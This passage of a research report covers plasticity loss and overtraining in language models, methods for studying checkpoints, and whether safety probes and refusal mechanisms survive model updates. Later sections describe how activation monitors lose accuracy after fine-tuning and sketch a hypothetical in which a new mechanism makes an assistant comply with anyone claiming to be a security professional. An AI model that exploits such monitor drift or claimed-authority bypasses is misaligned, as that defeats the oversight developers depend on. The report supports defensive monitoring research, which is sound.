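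At the end of each cycle, a copy of the model trained on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which they chose because it has little in common with the other eight languages. They measured the copy's loss on held-out Vietnamese every 95 steps and calculated the area under the resulting curve (AUC). A fast learner reaches a low loss early, so a smaller area means faster learning. The result after cycle k is the percentage change since the first cycle:

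100 × (AUC_k / AUC_1 − 1)

If the area were 2.700 after the first cycle and 2.727 after the twentieth, the result would be +1%, a slight slowdown.

At the start of each language, the researchers reset the optimiser, the part of the training program that keeps running statistics on past updates, so stale statistics cannot explain the results. They also kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, which rules out annealing (gradually lowering the rate) as an explanation.

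In the larger models, training on other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn, with an improvement of up to 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model and more than 1.5% in the largest. Every model's curve eventually turned upwards as Vietnamese became harder to learn. This happened straight after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues define the onset of plasticity loss as the lowest point of the curve, which is when a model learns Vietnamese faster than at any other time in its training.

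The decline after that is gradual. The 27-million-parameter model began to get worse at the 16th language task and was back to its first-cycle result by about the 64th. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call the effect "relatively small". The choice of earlier language matters about as much. For the same model, the area was 2% larger after training on Japanese alone than after training on English alone. To locate more precisely where each decline began, the researchers ran extra tests, but only after Chinese, German and Russian, which had similar effects on Vietnamese. They then averaged neighbouring results in threes.

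The training set for each language held 100 billion tokens, so any run longer than 20 cycles must have repeated some text. Every decline began before that point, but repetition may have added to it later.

### The onset law and its reach

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to the eight onsets:

T = 1.3×10⁻⁵·P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the onset. For a model with one billion parameters, the law gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For seven billion parameters, it gives about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens. Because the exponent, 0.8269, is below 1, doubling a model's size multiplies the amount of training before the onset by only 1.77. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays the problem but can't remove it.

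| Parameters | Observed onset (tasks) | Onset by the law (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

The trend is clear, but the power law fits some models poorly. The 53-million-parameter model lasted as long as one 50% larger. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10 and is within two standard errors of 1, the value that would mean no diminishing returns. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well as the power law, though it was worse at predicting models left out of the fit.

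The figure of 9 trillion tokens is a rough guess, because estimates outside the tested range depend heavily on the choice of formula. At one billion parameters, the straight line and the power law give nearly the same answer. At seven billion, 22 times the size of the largest model tested, the straight line gives 12.6 trillion tokens, while a third formula, in which the onset rises with the logarithm of model size, gives 0.9 trillion.

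### Steady data and the search for a cause

To test whether abrupt changes of language cause the decline, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly too. The 27-million-parameter model fell back to its starting result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when it trained on one language at a time. Switching languages probably speeds up the decline, but the decline also happens without it, as it did for the robot on a floor with constant friction. Ordinary pretraining could therefore reduce a model's ability to learn before deployment.

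They then checked three measurements that researchers had linked to plasticity loss or poor training in earlier work. None tracked it reliably:

- **Weight size.** The average weight usually grew during training. But in the 106-million-parameter model it shrank from the 8th cycle to the 20th, just as learning was getting worse, and in the 53-million-parameter model it grew while learning was still improving.
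- **Dormant units.** These are units whose average activity is at most 1% of the average for their layer. They made up more than 95% of one layer in the 53-million-parameter model. In the 12-million-parameter model their share stopped rising after the fifth cycle, although its learning kept getting worse.
- **Attention entropy.** This measures how widely an attention head, a component that selects which earlier tokens to use, spreads its attention. Heads that had narrowed to a few tokens became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter one.

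For now, the direct test is the only dependable way to detect the problem, but running one Vietnamese test per cycle adds an eighth to the compute needed for training.

The evidence on how to reduce the problem is better than the evidence on what causes it. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models with more decay than the usual setting of 0.1 generally learned the new tasks better. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used only 0.1, so stronger decay might delay the onsets they reported.

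Fully resetting a language model's weights is a poor remedy for lost plasticity. *FIRE* (2026), which proposes a method of partly resetting a network's weights, compared existing models with fully reset ones in continual pretraining. The existing model's advantage shrank as the first phase of training got longer, but the fully reset model still did no better. Even a model that has lost some plasticity benefits from what it already knows.

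### Overtrained models that fine-tune worse

A related problem appears when developers fine-tune models after very long pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving up to the last one, at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on an instruction-following test, and 2% lower on a science test. It performed about as well as a version pretrained on half as much text. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

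Their explanation is that a change of a given size does more damage to a model that has trained for longer. To test this, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. More pretraining improved the original model but also increased the damage from the noise. As pretraining grew longer, the noisy model first got better and then worse.

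They also worked out the effect mathematically for a simplified network, a two-layer linear one of width d. It learns features of the data one at a time, in order of strength σ₁ > σ₂ > …, and noise with variance γ² then disturbs every weight. Learning the nth feature changes the noisy network's expected loss by at least

(2dγ² − σ_n)·σ_n

If 2dγ² is 1, a strong feature with σ = 3 gives −6, which leaves room for a large improvement. A weak feature with σ = 0.5 gives +0.25, so learning it makes the noisy network worse. Only weak features remain late in training, and learning each one adds more fragility than benefit.

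Fine-tuning differs from random noise, and a lower learning rate limits the damage it does. Springer and colleagues therefore chose the best learning rate for each small model on each of six fine-tuning tasks. With enough pretraining, loss on general web text still rose for four of the tasks, and performance on the new task itself fell for two.

Springer and colleagues point out a weakness in the OLMo-1B comparison. The checkpoints came from a single annealed run, so the later ones had both seen more text and reached a lower learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the learning rate is the main cause. They looked at SmolLM3 and Apertus, two open models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, whose learning rates stayed constant for most of pretraining and then fell. Both models' sensitivity to noise was flat during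 the constant phase and rose sharply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, but the timing is hard to explain by the amount of text alone. The evidence also fits with *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, in which models that skipped annealing could score poorly after pretraining but best after fine-tuning. The amount of training may still matter. Springer and colleagues annealed the learning rate to zero for all their small models, and the ones trained for longer were still more fragile. But longer annealed runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so those experiments can't fully separate the effect of low learning rates from the effect of more training.

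Catastrophic overtraining also differs somewhat from loss of plasticity. Much of the damage is to abilities the model already had, which makes it closer to forgetting. Rofin and colleagues even describe overtrained models as more prone to learn new features as well as to lose old ones. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that their law agrees with the OLMo results, since it puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for one billion parameters and 9 trillion for seven billion. This agreement is encouraging, but the law and the OLMo results are based on different measurements.

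If the law holds at this scale, pretraining matters more than deployment. A seven-billion-parameter CodeBot that learns from a billion tokens of use a day would need almost 25 years to get through 9 trillion tokens. But Meta trained its open model Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens before releasing it, and the law puts the onset for that model at roughly 10 trillion. Such a model would already be past the onset when it was deployed, though it could still learn.

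### Whether the starting checkpoint matters

Hernandez-Garcia, Springer and their colleagues all find that a model's earlier training affects how it responds to further training. These results seem to contradict the continual-pretraining law of Wang and colleagues, in which the effect of switching to new data doesn't depend on the starting checkpoint.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues trained models of 106 million parameters, as did Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues. The length of training is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues' runs on legal documents had 40,000 steps of pretraining and 10,000 of further training, at 4 million tokens a step, or 200 billion tokens in total. The model of the same size in the Vietnamese experiment began to decline only at 310 billion. If their other runs were about as long, Wang and colleagues stopped too early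 to see the decline, especially in their larger models.

The two groups also measured different things. In Wang and colleagues' law, the gap caused by the switch does not depend on the starting point, but the total loss on the new data does. At a constant learning rate, the law predicts that more pretraining always lowers this total, so it cannot produce the upturn in the Vietnamese results. If those results are right, the law must fail in long enough runs.

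The learning rate is the most likely explanation for Springer and colleagues' results. Wang and colleagues compared starting points at a constant rate, and Rofin and colleagues found that sensitivity stays flat under that condition. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a run with a falling rate. The starting point could therefore matter little before annealing and a good deal after it. However, Wang and colleagues' formula also fitted their annealed runs closely, so annealing probably had little extra effect on forgetting in those models.

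None of this accounts for the results of Liew and Kato, whose law for the loss after a second stage of training is

L = A·D₁^−α₁·D₂^(−α₂ + α₃·log D₁) + E

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, and α₃·log D₁ is the interaction between them. The interaction isn't just an effect of annealing, because it also appeared when the second stage started from checkpoints saved before the learning rate fell. Long training is also unlikely to explain it, because the study's training budgets start at about 200 tokens per parameter, while the 106-million-parameter model in the Vietnamese experiment needed about 2,900 before the trend reversed.

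But the effect is small. For the checkpoints saved before annealing, including the interaction reduced the typical prediction error from 0.0024 to 0.0014. Wang and colleagues say only that their curves "tend to overlap", and a difference this small could easily go unnoticed. Liew and Kato's law also predicts that a heavily pretrained model will eventually fall behind a less pretrained one when both are trained on the same new data. They looked for this in small models they had enlarged between the two stages, with up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the results were too noisy to tell.

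A developer who makes a short series of updates from a checkpoint saved before annealing can probably ignore the model's earlier training. But most developers anneal a model before releasing it, so an assistant that starts learning from its users at release would start from the kind of checkpoint that further training damages most easily.

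## Studying training through checkpoints when there is no final model

Dormant units and narrowed attention did not explain why some networks learn more slowly late in training. Researchers usually look for causes inside a model by comparing checkpoints from different points in a run. Methods that need a final checkpoint can't be applied to a system that keeps learning. Most other methods can, although some rest on assumptions that are questionable even in ordinary training.

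### Public checkpoints and the learning-rate problem

Outsiders can study training through checkpoints because a few developers publish them. Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, includes 154 checkpoints for each model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its OLMo models from pretraining and a later stage called mid-training. A researcher can run the same test on every checkpoint and plot the scores to see when an ability appeared.

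The learning rate makes these plots harder to interpret, as it did with the OLMo-1B results. For OLMo-2 7B, it fell slowly over 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and then to zero over 50 billion tokens of mid-training, so later checkpoints have had more annealing as well as more training.

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared a checkpoint 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with a model whose whole run, including annealing, lasted 40 billion tokens. Their accuracy on common-sense questions was almost the same, at 49.1% and 49.4%. The researchers then fine-tuned both on 100,000 mathematics examples and gave them 16 attempts at each of the easiest problems in a test set. The mid-run checkpoint solved 9.4% of the problems at least once, and the completed model solved 18.0%. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing annealing and to differences in data repetition.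 The result is hard to reconcile with *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, in which models that skipped annealing could do best after fine-tuning. In both studies, though, checkpoints that differ in annealing are not comparable.

EvoLM avoids the problem by giving every model its own complete schedule. The suite has over 100 models, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, and covers pretraining, continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This makes comparisons fair, but every point on a curve needs a separate run, and nobody can retrain a deployed system from scratch for each measurement.

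When a training run has no end, researchers can compare checkpoints saved at the same constant learning rate, or anneal a copy of each one before testing it. It is a mistake to compare an annealed release with later checkpoints that are not annealed. If CodeBot's developer raised the learning rate after release so that it could learn from users, the first few checkpoints would probably look worse than the release just because they had not been annealed.

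### Methods that need an endpoint

The best-known endpoint method comes from work on grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, gets new ones right. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With 113 numbers on the clock, 100 + 20 gives 7. They found that the finished network turns each number into a rotation and combines the rotations. Its score for a candidate answer c to the sum a + b is roughly a sum of terms of the form

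cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each term is largest when c is the right answer. The network uses only a few frequencies k, called its key frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to build two measures for earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, so it measures how well the general method already works. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are removed, so it measures how much the network still relies on memorising. These measures showed that the general method developed smoothly, well before the network suddenly improved on new examples.

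Both measures depend on the frequencies that the final network uses. An invented example shows what happens to them if training goes on. Let R(t) be the restricted loss at step t, and define progress as the share of its total fall that has taken place:

P(t) = (R(0) − R(t)) / (R(0) − R(T))

Suppose R starts at 4.7, about the loss from guessing among 113 answers. Training stops at step 20,000, when the network uses frequencies 14 and 35. Computed with those frequencies, R is 2.7 at step 10,000 and 0.7 at the end. By step 10,000, R has therefore fallen by 2.0 of the total 4.0, or 50%.

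Suppose training continues to step 40,000 on slightly different data, and the network replaces frequency 14 with 52. The researchers recalculate R for frequencies 35 and 52 and get 4.2 at step 10,000, 3.8 at step 20,000 and 0.2 at step 40,000. The step-10,000 checkpoint is then only 0.5/4.5, or 11%, of the way to the step-40,000 solution. The step-20,000 checkpoint drops from 100% to 20%, although its weights and its accuracy at addition have not changed.

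Even a small change of task can make these measures unreliable. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied restricted loss to networks that had learned modular subtraction. These networks also depended on frequencies outside the key set, so the restricted loss was much worse than their actual loss.

Distance to the final weights, ‖θ_t − θ_T‖, has the same weakness, because every new endpoint changes all the earlier distances. Distance from the release checkpoint is always available, but the weights could move far while behaviour stays almost unchanged. The more promising approach is to find a circuit in the released model and measure how much of it remains in later checkpoints. This reverses the direction of a progress measure, which looks for the final model's circuit in earlier checkpoints. It would detect the loss of the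 original circuit but miss any new circuit that formed after release.

### Probes and curvature at a single checkpoint

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. Activations are the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes text. Researchers can train a new probe at any checkpoint, so they don't need a final model. Reusing an old probe on a later checkpoint is riskier, because the model may no longer represent the property in the same way.

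Curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises around the current weights, can also be measured without a final model. The standard measure takes too much compute for large models, so Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, used critical sharpness, which takes less. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the next weight update would raise the loss. Estimating it takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

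In OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness fell quickly at first and then rose through the rest of pretraining and mid-training. The learning rate probably explains much of this rise. In plain gradient descent, sharpness tends to climb to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stay near it, so halving the learning rate doubles the level sharpness can reach. In an unending run at a constant learning rate, sharpness would probably level off and reveal little about what the model was learning.

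A variant called relative critical sharpness is more useful for continual learning. It takes the update direction from one loss, L₂, and finds the smallest step that would raise another, L₁:

η_c(1→2) = the smallest η for which L₁(θ − ηΔθ₂) > L₁(θ)

Kalra and colleagues used it to choose how much pretraining text to mix into mathematics training for OLMo-2 7B. Their measurements, made without updating the model, suggested about 70% pretraining text. They then trained the model on 1 billion tokens with different mixtures, and about 60% gave the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge.

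For CodeBot, L₂ could be the loss on tonight's corrections from users and L₁ the loss on a set of correct refusals. If the planned learning rate were below η_c(1→2), the next step would not raise the loss on the refusals. But this holds for only one step, so the developer would have to keep measuring as the weights changed. The measurement also covers only the kinds of requests in the refusal set.

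### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the data constrain a model's weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

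V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and λ is the coefficient. For the two-weight loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the volume of good settings. For w₁²·w₂⁴, λ is ¼, and halving the tolerance removes only 16% of them. A lower λ means that the weights can move more freely without doing harm.

Nobody can compute this volume for a language model, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. A program makes many small random changes to the weights, favouring those that keep the loss low and stay near the checkpoint w*. The estimate is

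λ̂ = nβ·(average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

where nβ controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ̂ through the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the plateaus in the λ̂ curve, and most stages matched a change in what the model could do. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then learned common longer sequences, and then formed a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

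The theory gives a reason to expect such stages. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of nL + λ·ln n, where L is the solution's loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.50 and λ = 10, and a more complex one has L = 0.49 and λ = 20. The learner prefers the simple one until n reaches about 9,100, and the complex one after that. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so Hoogland and colleagues treat this as an analogy.

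The definition requires w* to be a local minimum of the average loss, meaning that no small change to the weights would lower it. A model in the middle of training is not at a local minimum, since training is still finding changes that lower the loss. Hoogland and colleagues used an nβ of about 21.7. With that value, if a checkpoint had a loss of 3.00 and the samples had an average loss of 3.20, λ̂ would be 4.3. But if the sampler found better weights nearby and the average was 2.98, λ̂ would be −0.43, which is impossible for a volume exponent. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are not local minima. They got stable estimates by keeping the samples close to the checkpoint, but they say that why this works is an open problem.

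The definition also requires a fixed data distribution, because the loss is averaged over a particular kind of text. For a deployed assistant that text keeps changing, so λ can change even if the weights stay the same. A model close to a minimum for last month's requests may be far from one for this month's. Changes in the learning rate could also affect the estimate. In an image model that Lau and colleagues trained, higher learning rates gave lower values of λ̂.

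One partial solution is to replace the correct answers in the data with the checkpoint's own outputs, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) did. The checkpoint then predicts the data perfectly, so it is at a minimum of the loss by construction. Similarly, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measured how far a change in the weights moves the model's predictions from the original ones. With a fixed set of inputs, this approach works for any checkpoint in an unending run. But it measures how much the weights can change without changing the model's current behaviour, which may have little to do with how well that behaviour fits the world.

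Ji and colleagues tested whether such measurements reflect real mechanisms. They used interventions to identify the circuit in Pythia-1B for closing nested brackets correctly, then measured all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks at all 154 checkpoints. When a component's average curvature changed between neighbouring checkpoints, its effect on the output tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so the measure was less good at picking out particular components. They also found that the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its size, far enough to change the model's predictions. This casts some doubt on earlier estimates for large models.

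The computation required is another obstacle. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 GPU-hours to cover the checkpoints of their 3-million-parameter model. Their estimates were also too noisy late in training to support conclusions, which matters here because a system that never stops learning is late in training most of the time.

### Comparing two checkpoints

Any two checkpoints can be compared without an endpoint. The simplest comparison uses the loss on each token. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much the gains on some tokens cancel the losses on others:

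D = 1 − |Σ Δℓ_i| / Σ |Δℓ_i|

Here Δℓ_i is the change in loss on token i. If one token improves by 0.3 and another worsens by 0.2, D is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. In models of up to 472 million parameters, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 as the loss curve flattened early in training. The curve flattened mainly because improvements on some tokens were cancelled by worsening on others, and much less because the changes on each token got smaller.

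For an assistant that keeps learning, D could reveal a lot of turnover behind a steady average loss, as long as the test text stayed the same. Mircea and colleagues compare step t with step 2t, which becomes impractical as a run gets longer because each comparison covers half of the run so far. A fixed gap would be better, because D tends to fall as the gap widens.

Model diffing compares what two models represent. It often relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Ideally each entry, called a feature, corresponds to one recognisable concept. Researchers can train a new dictionary for each checkpoint, but then some of the differences they find may come from the dictionaries rather than the models. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes these autoencoders as particularly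 effective for model diffing, but warns that their interpretability can vary between runs.

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by training one dictionary on both models at once. Each feature has a single activity level f_j but two directions, d_j for the old model and d′_j for the new one. The ratio

‖d′_j‖ / (‖d_j‖ + ‖d′_j‖)

is near 0 for a feature that exists only in the old model, near 1 for one that exists only in the new model, and near ½ for one they share. A crosscoder covers only the checkpoints that went into its training, so every update would need a new one. Linking many together would also multiply their errors. If each link matched 99% of features correctly and the errors were independent, only 32% would still be correct after 113 updates. Comparing every new checkpoint directly with the release would avoid this, though the two would have less and less in common.

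Linear mode connectivity asks whether two sets of weights lie in the same low-loss region. Researchers average the weights of checkpoints A and B in different proportions and measure how far the loss rises above a straight line between the two:

barrier = max over α of [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

If both checkpoints have a loss of 2.0 and the equal average of their weights has a loss of 2.6, the barrier is at least 0.6. The barrier is easy to compute after any update, but L is again measured on one kind of data. Two checkpoints could have no barrier on ordinary code and a high one on requests for malware. A low barrier also doesn't mean the two models behave alike.

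### Whether features and probes survive an update

Several experiments in 2026 tested how well tools built for one version of a model work on the next. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on separate tasks that included logic, arithmetic and refusing harmful requests. Chopra trained most copies on 2,000 examples. At intervals, Chopra put the activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

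The similarity of the raw activations never fell below 0.96, but the features changed much more. In a late layer, their similarity fell to 0.71 after refusal training and 0.56 after logic training, and it was still falling when training ended. Chopra concludes that stable activations hide substantial changes in meaning.

That may be too strong. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length, and the autoencoder sets a feature to zero whenever it falls below a threshold. A small shift could therefore switch many features on or off without affecting the model much. Measuring how much random noise of the same size lowers the similarity would help settle this.

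Chopra also reports that refusal training, unlike the other tasks, disrupted three times as many features in an early layer as in a late one. But the method takes ten features from each unusual direction of change, and it found three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer. The ratio therefore comes from four directions in a single model.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found a narrower effect in the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where fine-tuning on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of features. The two results may be compatible, because a few large shifts can greatly lower overall similarity.

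The best evidence on probes comes from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan trained linear probes on two open models and retested them, unchanged, after twelve kinds of update to the models. Duan measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, AUC fell by at least 0.05 for about 2% of probes. It fell that much for 43% of probes after training with an adapter, and for 54% when the adapter was trained on a quantized model. After adapter training, about one in seven probes fell below 0.70, the level under which Duan counts a probe as unusable. Merging the adapter into the weights made almost no difference, so the cause was the training itself.

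Some probes were much more fragile than others. This table covers all twelve kinds of update:

| What the probe detects | Median change in AUC | Median change in detection rate at 1% false alarms | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −0.100 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21% | 4% |
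| Unsafe requests among harmless lookalikes | −0.005 | −0.033 | 8% | 0% |

Small changes in AUC can hide larger practical losses. A monitor on a busy service has to keep false alarms rare, and at a 1% false-alarm rate, the typical probe for harmful requests missed an additional tenth of those requests.

The information usually survived the updates, as new probes trained on the updated models regained a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired old probes without labelled examples, by running the same prompts through both versions and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, by the lenient standard of recovering at least half the lost performance. The probes for personal information and harmful requests recovered almost completely.

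Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, give the probe the angles between an example's activations and those of several hundred fixed reference examples, instead of the raw activations. After an update, the developer only has to run the reference examples through the new model. These probes held up better than ordinary ones when a model was updated. Even when moved to a different model, they kept on average at least 85% of their advantage over guessing. But some transfers failed even though the new model still carried the information.

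Steering vectors, which developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, are also directions in activation space, so the same drift could affect them. Duan's repair might work for them too, but good results with probes would not prove it, because a direction can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after it has stopped influencing the model's behaviour.

All these experiments used one update or a short series of updates. If drift continues in the same direction, a probe that still works after one adapter could fail after fifty. Repairs might work better over many updates, because a developer can always fit the map directly to the release checkpoint.

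### Barez's proposal to check mechanisms

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests that developers check whether a model still has the mechanisms behind its refusals, as well as whether it refuses. He compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while the engine modifies itself. Developers would check whether each safety-relevant feature had survived "the last million updates". He acknowledges that mature tools for this don't exist, and gives three reasons to build them.

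The first argument is efficiency. If 50 features implement refusal, a program can check those 50 instead of testing large numbers of prompts. This is a good argument if the list is complete and stays complete. A list from January would not include a mechanism that formed in May and led CodeBot to comply whenever a user claimed to be a security professional. The original refusal features could remain intact while the new mechanism overrode them. The list also would not reveal new knowledge of exploits, the first danger in Barez's example. Other components can also take over when one fails, so damage to a feature doesn't always damage the behaviour.

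Barez also argues that checks on internal structure could run after every batch of updates, whereas behavioural tests take too many resources to run that often. The 2026 results support this, since running a few hundred reference examples through a model and fitting Duan's map both take little compute. But repairing the probes is essential, because without it nearly half the alarms in Duan's adapter experiments could have gone off while the information was still there.

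His remaining reason is early warning, since a mechanism might decay before behaviour changes. Grokking provides some support. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), summarising work by Nanda and colleagues, explains that the components behind the sudden improvement formed before it showed up in the test loss. But that was a tiny network gaining an ability, and the researchers knew which components to look for because they had already studied the finished model. Refusal is easier in one respect, because the mechanism exists at release and can be studied then, but it is unknown whether it decays gradually enough to give a warning.

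*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) comes close to what Barez has in mind. It studies how fine-tuning on narrow data can make a model misbehave much more widely. At each checkpoint, the method runs 115 neutral prompts and measures how far the average activation has moved along fixed directions for character traits. For comparison, it also tracks 256 features from an autoencoder trained on the original model. A statistical model then predicts the misbehaviour score from these movements. The researchers fitted it on 100–160 checkpoints whose scores they already knew, so the method could reduce the number of behavioural tests but can't replace them. A change in the kind of training data might also require a new calibration.

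Duan's results also show why finding a feature is not enough. The most durable probe detected unsafe requests, but a model can detect an unsafe request and still comply with it. A developer would also need to disable the mechanism in a copy of the updated model and check that the copy refuses less often. Ji and colleagues ran this kind of intervention on all of Pythia-1B's checkpoints, but they studied bracket matching, which, unlike refusal, always has a known correct answer and an algorithm whose steps are written down in advance.

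## Measuring change in a model's behaviour over time

Probes and curvature measurements need access to a model's weights or activations. Customers, academics and many regulators can only send a model requests and read its replies. They can detect a change with relatively few requests, but they need many more to work out how much has changed and whether it matters. This is harder still when the requests people make are also changing.

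### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The most quoted comparison of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They gave both versions the same prompts on eight tasks. These are GPT-4's results on seven of them:

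| Task | What the score counts | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, an arithmetic exercise | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion polls | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Short programs | Replies that ran and passed tests unedited | 52.0% | 10.0% |
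| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

On the eighth task, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about 2 points.

Formatting caused most of the fall in GPT-4's programming score. Chen and colleagues sent each reply unedited to LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests. The June version of GPT-4 put marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window but are not valid Python. Once Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, the March version passed 52% of the problems and the June version passed 70%. GPT-4 had become worse at following the instruction to send only code, but it had probably become better at writing code. The evidence for this improvement is limited, because there were only 50 problems and the number solved rose from 26 to 35.

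The 70% figure comes from a revised version of the paper. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) had criticised the first version for not checking whether the code was correct. They also noticed that all 500 numbers in the prime-number task were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version almost all composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing.

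The revised paper added 500 composite numbers, and the March version still scored 84%. This result differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's because the two tests used different kinds of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. A model that spots small factors and otherwise guesses "prime" will therefore do well on Chen and colleagues' set and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

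Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a model's capabilities differ from its behaviour. Pretraining gives a model its capabilities and is too expensive to repeat often, while regular fine-tuning changes which of them the model shows in response to a given prompt. They found no evidence in the study that GPT-4 had lost a capability, but they accepted that a change in behaviour can be just as damaging to someone who has built a product on the model. A program that runs GPT-4's code automatically would have failed in June, however good the code was.

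### Detecting that something has changed

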